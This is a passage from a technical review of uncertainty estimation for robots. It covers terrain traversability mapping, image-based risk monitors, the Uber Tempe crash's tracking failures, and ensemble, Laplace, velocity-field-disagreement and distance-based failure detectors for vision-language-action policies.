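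In a simulation built from two real forests, one for training and one for testing, avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate by up to 30%, though the robot took longer to arrive. Cai and colleagues then trained the system on five minutes of walking with the four-legged robot and tested it in much taller vegetation. The robot completed all six trials without help when the system penalized unfamiliar terrain, but without the penalty it got stuck and people had to steer it out. EVORA does not model errors in the terrain labels separately, and Cai and colleagues warn that it may fail if a change of season or lighting causes the network that produces the labels to make mistakes.

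*ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr et al., 2026) starts one stage earlier, with uncertainty about the shape of the ground. A laser scanner on a small robot gets no readings from the bottom of a ditch, and many mapping systems fill the gap with a smooth average surface, which looks safe to cross. ProTrav fits the scan with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between measured points and becomes less certain further away from them. It then samples many complete surfaces consistent with the readings and calculates the slope, roughness and step height of each.

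The order of these operations matters. If two neighbouring map cells have the same mean height, each with a standard deviation of 20 cm, a map of mean heights shows no step between them. Across sampled surfaces, the average step is about 23 cm if the cells' errors are independent, but about 7 cm if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, as they might on smooth ground. Averaging the heights first therefore hides the step, and sampling each cell separately exaggerates it when the errors are correlated like this.

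ProTrav combines the three features into a cost for every surface and gives the planner the mean cost plus 1.645 standard deviations. Zuo and colleagues compared it with a map of mean heights, using the same planner, on two simulated routes beside a partly hidden cliff, with ten trials per route for each setting. The robot reached the goal in 20% and 0% of trials on the two routes with the mean map, and in 90% on both with ProTrav. When ProTrav used only the mean cost, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials on one route but fell in every trial on the other. On mountain terrain with dense laser readings, every setting with this planner succeeded in every trial, although the robot generally tilted less with ProTrav.

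The method accounts only for geometry. In one outdoor test, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil and headed straight up it because that slope had a better shape than the alternative. A supervisor stopped the run because the soil offered little grip.

Tests on a full-size off-road vehicle suggest the same thing, but they were much smaller. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned from about four hours of expert driving and predicts a distribution of costs for each map cell. On a snowy 1.4 km course, a version that used the mean cost collided twice and averaged 4.79 m/s. A more cautious version, which gave more weight to the high end of the distribution, had no collisions and averaged 4.49 m/s. The mean-cost version planned a path through traffic cones on the course, which were not in the training data, while the cautious version drove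 around them.

The uncertainty was high enough around these cones, but nothing in the training ensures that it will be high for other unfamiliar objects. Triest and colleagues call the uncertainty estimate rudimentary. The 80% reduction in navigation errors they report seems to use a baseline that also lacked the system's ability to fill gaps in the map, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the uncertainty estimate. The software also becomes more cautious at high speed and less cautious when the vehicle is barely moving. This helps the vehicle push through tall grass, but it could also make it take more risk in front of a rock.

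A single cost per cell also cannot capture how the danger depends on the way the vehicle crosses the cell. A ditch that is harmless head-on can tip a vehicle that enters at an angle. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) therefore predicts a risk distribution as a smooth function of the approach angle. The planner can evaluate this function for any angle without running the network again. *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) instead calculates how uncertainty about the ground affects a specific position and tilt of the vehicle.

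### A risk score straight from the camera

A robot arm at a workbench can compute a risk score directly from each image, without a map. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) presents such a monitor for three tasks on a test board: picking up a peg, placing it and opening a small door. The arm has a camera near its gripper and repeats a path that a person has shown it.

The monitor shrinks each image to 64 × 64 grey pixels, and a network compresses these into 12 numbers. It adds a thirteenth number for how far the task has progressed, because an open door is a fault at the start of the door-opening task and the goal at the end. A Gaussian process, trained on frames that people labelled safe (0) or risky (1), then outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The risk score is

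$$r = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \mu + \sigma)\big)$$

The robot pauses when $r$ exceeds 0.5. A familiar safe frame might have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives $r = 0.15$. If a hand enters the frame, the mean may barely change, but a standard deviation of 0.7 would make the robot pause. The person then labels the scene as safe or risky, and the monitor retrains on the new example. Training took between 16 and 36 seconds per task, and computing a score took about 35 milliseconds.

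The Gaussian process was right in 92 to 99% of cases when the faults were of a kind included in training, and an ordinary neural network was right in 91 to 94%. Of 100 examples of new faults, such as hands and tangled cables, the Gaussian process recognised 85 and the network 38. But the Gaussian process labels everything safe when the training data contain only safe runs, so Vanc and colleagues added plain black and plain white images labelled as risky.

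The score can't be read as a probability. A value of 0.6 can mean that the scene resembles a known fault or nothing in the training data. The compression step also has to suit the task. When it reduced an image to 12 numbers, it blurred details such as the peg's rotation, and a poorly compressed image often caused a false alarm. With more than 16 numbers, even familiar images could get a high uncertainty. The figures in the paper's "False-Alarm" row are the share of "safe" verdicts that were correct, so they don't show how often the monitor interrupted a good run. All the tests took place in a laboratory with steady lighting and a fixed camera path, which make unusual images much easier to spot than they would be from a moving vehicle.

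### Tracked objects and the Tempe crash

A moving robot also needs to predict where other things are going. A tracker links successive detections of an object and estimates its position and velocity. Suppose a tracker estimates a person's position with a standard deviation of 0.3 m and their velocity with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If the person disappears behind a van for three seconds, the position variance grows from 0.09 to 0.09 + 0.2² × 3² = 0.45 m², a standard deviation of 0.67 m. A new detection reduces this uncertainty.

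The error in a velocity estimate depends on how long a history of positions it uses. If two positions are measured 0.1 s apart, each with an error of 0.3 m, the velocity error is about 4.2 m/s, roughly three times walking speed. If they are measured 2 s apart, the velocity error is about 0.2 m/s.

The type of object can be uncertain too, and a tracker can store this uncertainty as a set of probabilities and update them with each image. If "vehicle" and "bicycle" are equally likely, and the next image fits a bicycle twice as well, the probabilities become one third for vehicle and two thirds for bicycle. The tracker can then predict a path for each type while keeping a single position history for the object.

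The software in an Uber test car did not work this way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists how the software classified her and predicted her path as the car approached at about 45 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
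|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
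| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The sensors detected her for more than five seconds, but because her classification was uncertain, the software mispredicted her path.

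The software could have measured her sideways movement without labeling her correctly. Two seconds after the first detection, the car was still almost 70 m from the point of impact, and it needed about 42 m to stop under the software's braking limits (a deceleration of 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³). The repeated label changes were also a warning sign, and even a simple count of them could have served as an uncertainty score.

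The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had introduced because of concerns about false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking down, and phone records showed that a television programme was streaming. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking without fully replacing it. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

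## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between models

A robot's policy may never have learned what to do in a scene, even when its perception of that scene is accurate. Engineers can estimate this lack of knowledge by training several networks on the same demonstrations and measuring how much their outputs differ.

Suppose the demonstrations cover mugs that are 8, 10 and 12 cm tall, and two networks learn how high up to grip a mug of height $h$. Both can match every demonstration exactly and still differ by

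$$0.01\,(h-8)(h-10)(h-12)\ \text{cm}$$

The difference is 0.3 mm for a 9 cm mug and 9.6 cm for a 20 cm vase. Training would not have reduced the difference for the vase, because the loss covers only the heights in the data. Real networks can fit the same data in far more ways than this, and the fit a network reaches depends on its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Separately trained networks therefore tend to agree where examples are dense and diverge where they are sparse.

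### Deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives a simple way to do this. An engineer trains five networks on the full dataset, each with different random initial weights and a different random data order. Every network outputs a mean and a variance. At each control step, the robot runs all five on the same input and averages their means. The variance of the means is the epistemic part of the total variance, as in the steering example earlier. The same method works for networks that predict the robot's next state instead of its next action.

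In older ensembles of decision trees, each tree was often trained on its own random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made deep ensembles worse. A sample drawn with replacement, as large as the original dataset, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually perform better with more data.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The robot runs the network $T$ times on the same input, with different units off each time, and computes the variance of the outputs $\hat y_t$:

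$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2$$

The constant $c$ represents noise in the data and is the same for every input, so only the spread between passes can indicate that a scene is unfamiliar. Gal and Ghahramani showed that the procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all weights that are plausible given the data. The passes can run in parallel if the hardware allows it.

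However, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) points out that the method does not directly suit VLAs trained without dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues raised the more basic objection that any sensible estimate of uncertainty about the weights has to depend on the data, whereas the spread depends on the dropout rate, which engineers may choose without reference to the data.

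The Laplace approximation uses the training data to estimate how uncertain a network's weights are. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits David MacKay with the first extensive study of it, in 1992. The method starts from one trained network and measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For a single weight $w$ with trained value $w^*$, the loss near the minimum is roughly a constant plus $\tfrac{1}{2}k(w-w^*)^2$, and the method gives the weight a Gaussian distribution with variance $1/k$. The standard deviation is therefore 0.01 when the curvature $k$ is 10,000 and 0.5 when $k$ is 4. At run time, the robot can draw several sets of weights from this distribution and compare their outputs, much as it would with an ensemble.

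The full calculation is impossible for a policy with 550 million weights, because the table of curvatures would have about $3\times10^{17}$ entries. Engineers therefore approximate the table or treat only some of the weights as uncertain, often just those in the last layer. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found that such shortcuts performed about as well as other approximate Bayesian methods and typically required much less computation. The shortcuts work on already-trained networks, and packages such as *laplax* (2025) automate the fitting.

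### Comparing policies whose samples already vary

Flow and diffusion policies are harder to compare because a single policy can produce different actions for the same input. Suppose two identical policies each pass a mug on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the two paths are 20 cm apart. If a monitor draws one action chunk from each policy, the chunks will be 20 cm apart half the time, for an average distance of 10 cm. Because the policies are identical, this distance is entirely aleatoric.

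Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, therefore compare whole distributions of action chunks using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. The average divergence between pairs of policies gives an approximate upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. Computing the divergence directly would be far too slow because it requires the exact probability of individual chunks, but flow matching provides a shortcut.

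As before, $\tau$ is the mixing proportion, which rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk. Two policies predict the directions $v^1$ and $v^2$, and their distributions of partly denoised chunks are $p^1_\tau$ and $p^2_\tau$.

1. At $\tau = 0$ both distributions are the same random noise, so their divergence is zero. The final divergence is whatever builds up between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 1$.
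2. Probability moves along the predicted directions, so the divergence grows at the rate $\mathbb{E}\big[(v^1-v^2)\cdot(\nabla\log p^1_\tau-\nabla\log p^2_\tau)\big]$, averaged over the first policy's partly denoised chunks.
3. With the mixing rule used in flow matching, the direction at a point $x$ also determines the gradient there: $\nabla\log p_\tau(x) = \big(\tau v(x)-x\big)/(1-\tau)$. Subtracting one policy's gradient from the other's cancels $x$ and leaves $\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}(v^1-v^2)$.
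4. Inserting this into the growth rate and integrating gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|v^1-v^2\big\|^2\Big]\,d\tau$$

For two policies that each output a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means 0.2 apart, the integral gives 0.02, which matches the textbook value.

Römer and colleagues call the resulting score velocity-field disagreement (VFD). While the robot's policy denoises a chunk, the monitor runs a second policy on the same partly denoised chunks. It squares the differences between the two policies' predicted directions and adds them up with the weight $\tau/(1-\tau)$. In the mug example the score is zero, because identical policies predict the same direction from the same starting point.

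With ten denoising steps, the weights run from 0 for pure noise to 9 at the last step. If the two directions differed by the same amount at every step, going from 10 to 50 steps would raise the score by about 80%. An alarm threshold may therefore be valid only for the number of steps used to set it.

### Tests in simulation and on a real arm

Römer and colleagues created two policies by fine-tuning one pretrained model twice on the same demonstrations in different random orders. This takes much less compute than pretraining two models, but both policies inherit the original model's errors.

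Their main tests used SmolVLA, a small VLA with 550 million parameters. They ranked ten long LIBERO tasks by average VFD on the opening images and compared this with the ranking by failure rate. The rank correlation was 0.71 for VFD and 0.50 for the simple distance between sampled chunks. VFD's correlation was lower for two larger policies, at 0.53 and 0.44, but still higher than that of every alternative they tried.

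They then used VFD as an alarm during 1,800 simulated rollouts with changes to conditions such as cameras, lighting and layouts, and during 152 rollouts on a real Franka arm with unfamiliar objects in the background. They set the alarm threshold from successful rollouts in unaltered conditions, aiming for about 10% false alarms.

| Score | Failures caught, simulation | False alarms, simulation | Failures caught, real arm | False alarms, real arm |
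|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD, two policies | 92% | 34% | 60% | 13% |
| Unfamiliarity of the input (logpZO) | 99% | 63% | 90% | 51% |
| Spread of one policy's actions (ACE) | 75% | 25% | 22% | 15% |

VFD had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. It scored 0.79 in simulation and 0.73 on the real arm. On the real arm, the unfamiliarity score was close behind at 0.70 and raised alarms earlier. Its first alarm in a failed rollout came, on average, after 14% of the length of the task's longest rollout, compared with about half for VFD. It also scored higher there, 0.64 to 0.58, on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. When the robot had to put a Lego brick in a drawer, VFD caught only 30% of the failures.

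### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

Engineers can also use disagreement to find where more data would help. Römer and colleagues' procedure for this is called SAVE. In each round, it computes VFD on possible opening scenes and averages the scores for each task. It then draws tasks at random, with probability proportional to the average score raised to a power. For SmolVLA they used a power of 2.5, which makes a task with twice the average score 5.7 times as likely to be drawn. A person demonstrates each drawn task from the opening scene with the highest VFD, and both policies train on the new data.

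In simulation with SmolVLA, SAVE needed 50% fewer demonstrations than random selection to reach the same success rate, and 22% fewer than the same procedure with the next-best uncertainty score. On the real arm, 150 demonstrations chosen by SAVE gave an average success of 47%, compared with 39% for random selection, with partial credit for completed stages.

The saving may be smaller than this. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, repeated the simulated experiment with the released code. Random selection ended at 54.7% success, almost exactly as before. SAVE with VFD ended at 61.9%, down from 67.1% in the original study and slightly below the 64.4% reached with the rival score. Each study used only three training runs per method, so chance could explain the difference. Römer and colleagues had also tried five powers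 and reported the one with the highest final success, which tends to make a result look better than it is. Guided selection beat random selection in both studies.

Keller and colleagues also confirmed the correlation with task success, at 0.75, but the number of training demonstrations for each task correlated more strongly, at 0.82. At the start of the experiment, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations and the policy almost always failed them, so any score that separated those seven from the other three would correlate well with success.

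Within a task, VFD computed on the opening image was barely better than chance at identifying which starts led to failure, with an AUROC of 0.55. The benchmark partly explains this low score, because the policy often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another from the same start. When Keller and colleagues altered the scenes and instructions, the AUROC within tasks rose to 0.75.

### Perturbing the weights of one policy

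The second policy is the expensive part of VFD, and Lee and Har replace it with slightly altered copies of the first. They add random noise to selected weight matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,AB^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, so each copy needs little extra memory. The engineer chooses the strength $\sigma$. The layer multiplies its input $h$ by $W'$, so the noise shifts the layer's activations by an amount that depends on $h$. Keller and colleagues describe the method as perturbing hidden activations. All copies start from the same action noise, and each copy keeps its own weights fixed throughout a rollout. The score is the variance of the copies' actions, averaged over the last five chunks.

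Actions well supported by the training data should change little when the weights change slightly. In 6,000 rollouts of the VLA π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, disagreement between the original policy and four altered copies achieved an average AUROC of 0.866. Sampling five chunks from the original policy alone achieved 0.814. Failed rollouts ran longer, which may have inflated both figures.

The method's weakness is that its accuracy depends on the choice of $\sigma$, the size of the noise. Lee and Har used 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation. For a version of the same policy fine-tuned on a real arm, the best value was 0.1, and at 0.3 the AUROC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing. Tuning $\sigma$ on the real arm used ten failed rollouts, so the method needs some failures even though it needs no training. The objection to dropout applies here too, since the size of the noise does not come from the training data.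 In the final test on the real arm, with a black cup in place of the usual green one, the method reached an AUROC of 0.862, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs reached 0.948.

Römer and colleagues tried a similar substitute for their second policy. On their real arm, its balanced accuracy was 0.68, against 0.70 for a trained second policy with nearly the same running time. When they perturbed only the part that generates actions, and not the processing of images and instructions, balanced accuracy was at most 0.62. This suggests that much of the useful disagreement comes from that processing, and that two action heads on one shared vision-language model would be a poor substitute for two full policies.

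### Carrying uncertainty through the denoising steps

A Laplace approximation could also replace the second policy, but because a flow policy reuses its uncertain weights at every denoising step, the monitor has to calculate how the resulting errors build up in the finished chunk. BayesDiff, an earlier method for diffusion models, updates a mean and a variance at each step. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that when the denoising process adds no noise, BayesDiff's variance shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

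A simplified case shows why. Suppose uncertainty about the weights gives the predicted direction an error with standard deviation $g$, and the policy takes $T$ steps of size $1/T$. The policy uses one set of weights for the whole chunk, so the error is the same at every step. The $T$ contributions add up to one full error, with variance $g^2$. BayesDiff treats the weights as independent of the partly denoised chunk they have just produced, as if the policy drew new weights at each step. Independent errors partly cancel, and their total variance is only

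$$T\left(\frac{g}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{g^2}{T}$$

If $g$ is 0.2, the correct variance is 0.04. The naive calculation gives 0.004 with ten steps and 0.0004 with a hundred. Adding steps makes the chunk more accurate, so an engineer who does this to refine the policy would also unintentionally make it look more certain.

Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP) fixes this by also tracking the covariance $C$ between the chunk and the weights. In the simplified case, the chunk's variance $P$ and the covariance both start at zero, and each step updates them as follows:

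$$P_{i+1} = P_i + \frac{2C_i}{T} + \frac{g^2}{T^2}, \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i + \frac{g^2}{T}$$

After $T$ steps, $P$ equals $g^2$ for any $T$. Without the term in $C$, it would again be $g^2/T$.

BayesDiff also changed the order of the scenes. This does more harm than making every variance too small by the same factor, because a threshold set from data would shrink with the variance. On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff correctly identified at most 40% of the most and least uncertain scenes, while CoMP identified 77 to 93%. Both were compared with the Laplace approximation itself, computed from thousands of sampled weights, so the result shows that CoMP propagates that approximation accurately, but not that the approximation represents the policy's uncertainty correctly.

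The last layer may contain too little information. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues made instructions vaguer, the policy succeeded less often, but uncertainty estimated from the ordinary last layer hardly changed. They then also fed the policy's internal summary of the images and instruction into the last layer, with weights of zero so that the actions stayed the same. CoMP's uncertainty then rose as the instructions became vaguer.

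On nine simulated tasks, this version of CoMP detected failures with an accuracy of 0.79, the best of the single-policy methods compared. Ensembles of two trained policies did better on another set of tasks. On a data-centre GPU, CoMP took 1.85 seconds per chunk for π0.5 and 3.38 seconds for SmolVLA. This is far longer than the 0.4 seconds between plans in the earlier stopping example, so for now CoMP is more practical for choosing demonstrations than for stopping a moving robot.

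### Shared mistakes and the number of members

Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal a mistake they all make. Keller and colleagues cite several studies in which ensemble members converged to similar functions. Römer and colleagues argue that the members of their two-model ensembles did not, on the grounds that VFD still tracked task success well. This is weak evidence, because a count of demonstrations also tracked task success.

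Keller and colleagues provide more direct evidence from altered scenes. Disagreement between two policies distinguished these scenes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.97 when the instruction belonged to another task and named objects that were not there. The AUROC was only 0.62 when the robot's reported gripper position was wrong by 3 cm, which is enough to miss a cup's handle. It is also unclear how well VFD catches failures when a policy ignores a changed instruction and continues with the task it memorized. Römer and colleagues left altered instructions out of their failure-detection test because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those runs, too few for a fair comparison.

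Each extra ensemble member also takes time to train and run. In Keller and colleagues' experiment, the second policy and its scoring added about 15 GPU-hours over 15 rounds of data collection. A score based on one policy's distance to its training data added about 15 minutes and ranked the tasks equally well. On Römer and colleagues' real arm, the policy alone needed 170 milliseconds per chunk. A second member added 89 milliseconds, while three extra members added 251 and raised balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.78. In their simulated tests, fitting a Laplace approximation took about five hours per round, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second policy, and its uncertainty tracked success less well. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used a different version of the approximation that needs only one pass through the training data, so fitting time depends heavily on the implementation.

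If an ensemble has only two members, they may agree by luck. When their predictions of a single number, such as a steering angle, are normally distributed, two members will show less than a seventh of the true spread about 11% of the time. With four members, this happens about 0.4% of the time. An action chunk contains many numbers (350 for SmolVLA), so lucky agreement on all of them is much less likely, which may be why ensembles of two policies often work well.

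Two ensemble members are enough for deciding which tasks need more demonstrations, because Römer and colleagues found that adding members made little difference there. Two are also reasonable for an alarm if the robot cannot wait another 160 milliseconds per chunk. If it can wait, four are better. For a network that outputs only one or two numbers, the original recommendation of five still makes sense.

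## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from distance to the training data

An ensemble detects a gap in the training data only indirectly, when its members produce different outputs. Engineers can also look for the gap directly by storing the training observations and measuring how far the current observation is from them. This method needs only one policy, so it usually takes much less computation.

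Raw images are hard to compare by distance. A slight bump to the camera changes thousands of pixels without changing the task, while replacing an opaque mug with a glass one changes only a small patch of the image. Most methods therefore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes internally from its input. A policy already computes embeddings to choose its actions, so a monitor can use them with little extra computation.

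### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from the current embedding to the $k$ closest embeddings in the training data. Searching a large dataset at every step can be slow, so some monitors cluster the embeddings and measure the distance to the nearest cluster centre. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes both scores and a variant that also stores embeddings from failed runs and subtracts the distance to them.

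The Mahalanobis distance needs even less storage. The engineer computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the training embeddings, and the monitor scores a new embedding $x$ by

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

This measures distance in standard deviations. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the training data. A shift of 0.5 from the mean in the first number gives a distance of 0.5, but the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5. The method works best when the training embeddings form a single cluster. If they form two separate clusters, the mean falls in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar input at the mean gets the lowest possible score.

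*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) adapts the Mahalanobis distance to flow policies, whose embeddings depend on random noise as well as the image. The method feeds the policy the same noise sample every time, so that only the observation can change the embedding. It also computes a separate mean and covariance for each position in the action chunk and uses the largest distance as the score. Pooling all positions instead reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 1.00 to 0.67 for one policy on a real kitchen task.

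On a desktop graphics card, the distance score and a second check together added 3 milliseconds to the 136 that the X-VLA policy needs per chunk. The distance score tended to raise alarms early and did well when a robot kept repeating the same attempt. The combined monitor can still miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### Random network distillation and flow density

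Random network distillation starts with two networks that have the same structure but different random weights. The engineer freezes one, the target, whose outputs are arbitrary, and trains the other, the predictor, to reproduce those outputs on the training observations. At run time, the uncertainty score is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Training makes this difference small on familiar inputs. It is usually larger on unfamiliar inputs, where the predictor was not trained to match the target.

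*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that distillation matches an ensemble exactly when the networks are infinitely wide. In that case, half the average squared error over $K$ outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $K+1$ networks, so four outputs would give an estimate equivalent to that of a five-member ensemble. The proof requires the outputs to be statistically independent even though they share hidden layers, which is not exactly true of networks of ordinary width. It also assumes an ensemble with the predictor's structure, so the distillation error may not match the disagreement between full robot policies. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies distillation to a policy's own embeddings.

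A third approach estimates how probable the current observation is. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a flow network to transform familiar observations into Gaussian noise. The monitor passes each new observation through this network and uses the squared length of the result, $\|Z\|^2$, as a score called logpZO. For familiar observations of 100 numbers each, the score should average about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a score of 200 would be very unusual.

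Xu and colleagues compared nine scores, using thresholds set from successful runs alone. Across 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation, logpZO ranked among the best three 11 times, distillation 10 times and a cluster-distance score three times. On a real robot that handled towels, with far fewer rollouts, the three scores were almost level, ranking among the best three nine, eight and seven times out of 12. Computing logpZO took at most 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 action chunks. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

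Seligmann and colleagues tried all three approaches on the same embeddings from real robots. For the policy π0.5, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.73 for distillation and 0.76 for logpZO. Preparation took 70, 153 and 183 minutes respectively. The choice of embeddings affected the score more than the choice of method did. Distillation's score dropped from 0.73 to 0.49 when the noise in the embeddings was allowed to vary. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore a sensible first choice, and time is better spent choosing the embeddings than the method.

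### Feature collapse

All these scores fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same embedding as a familiar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem, known as feature collapse. Training does little to make a network preserve differences that don't help it fit the training data. If every mug in the demonstrations is opaque, the policy may never learn to represent transparency, and it can embed a glass tumbler close to the mugs. The monitor then gives the tumbler a low uncertainty score while the policy grips it like a mug.

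Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Even when the embeddings contain the right information, irrelevant directions in the embedding space can obscure it. For four larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the useful directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so an engineer cannot select them without examples of what the robot will meet.

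Robot training may cause a similar collapse. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov et al., 2025) compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. The study gave both models photographs of cups, bottles and knives, and plotted the embeddings of the objects' names. The original model's embeddings formed separate clusters, but OpenVLA's overlapped heavily. In a simulated test, OpenVLA also did worse than the original model at recognising most kinds of symbols, although it still recognised colours. The overlap appeared in two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, and the study did not test a distance score.

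One remedy is to train the network $f$ so that it roughly preserves distances between inputs:

$$a\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; b\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound prevents small input changes from causing large jumps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues enforce both bounds with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can enlarge differences between inputs. If a layer outputs $x + g(x)$, and $g$ changes at most half as much as $x$, distances after that layer are between 0.5 and 1.5 times what they were before.

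In a test that mixed ordinary objects with house numbers, one method's AUROC rose from 0.498 without the constraint to 0.959 with it, and a second method's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole gain. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu et al., 2021) found that single-pass methods like these detected unfamiliar images well but were poorly calibrated as conditions shifted. Adding such a constraint to an existing VLA would also require retraining it.

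### How a kernel-variance head works

Keller and colleagues avoid retraining by attaching a small calculation, which they call a kernel-variance head, to a finished policy. It uses a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that ProTrav fits to laser scans of the ground. The head stores embeddings $Z$ from the training demonstrations, called support points, and gives a new embedding $z$ the score

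$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z), \qquad k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity. It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length $\ell$. The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between the support points, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that allows for noise. With a single support point at distance $d$, the formula reduces to

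$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{-d^2/\ell^2}}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$, the score behaves as follows:

| Distance from the support point | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 ℓ | 0.22 |
| 1 ℓ | 0.63 |
| 2 ℓ | 0.98 |
| 3 ℓ | 0.9999 |

More support points lower the score. An embedding halfway between two of them, at distance $\ell$ from each, scores 0.35, compared with 0.63 if only one were present. Storing the same point twice makes almost no difference, because the matrix $K$ accounts for the overlap between support points.

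The score depends on how far a new observation is from the stored ones. Its formula contains no actions, successes or failures, so the head needs no failure labels. Fitting the head requires one pass of the policy over the stored observations and one matrix factorisation, which took well under a second for about 1,500 observations. Fitting does not change the policy's weights or actions. When new demonstrations arrive, the engineer refits the head, and the score at those observations drops to nearly zero.

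A score near zero means only that the demonstrations contain a similar observation. The policy may still have learned the wrong response to it.

Keller and colleagues tested two heads. The context head uses the policy's embedding of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. The decoder head uses an embedding from the part of the policy that generates actions, taken at the ninth of ten denoising steps and always with the same starting noise. Both heads rescale the embeddings before measuring distances, so the distances resemble Mahalanobis distances.

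### Comparison with a two-policy ensemble

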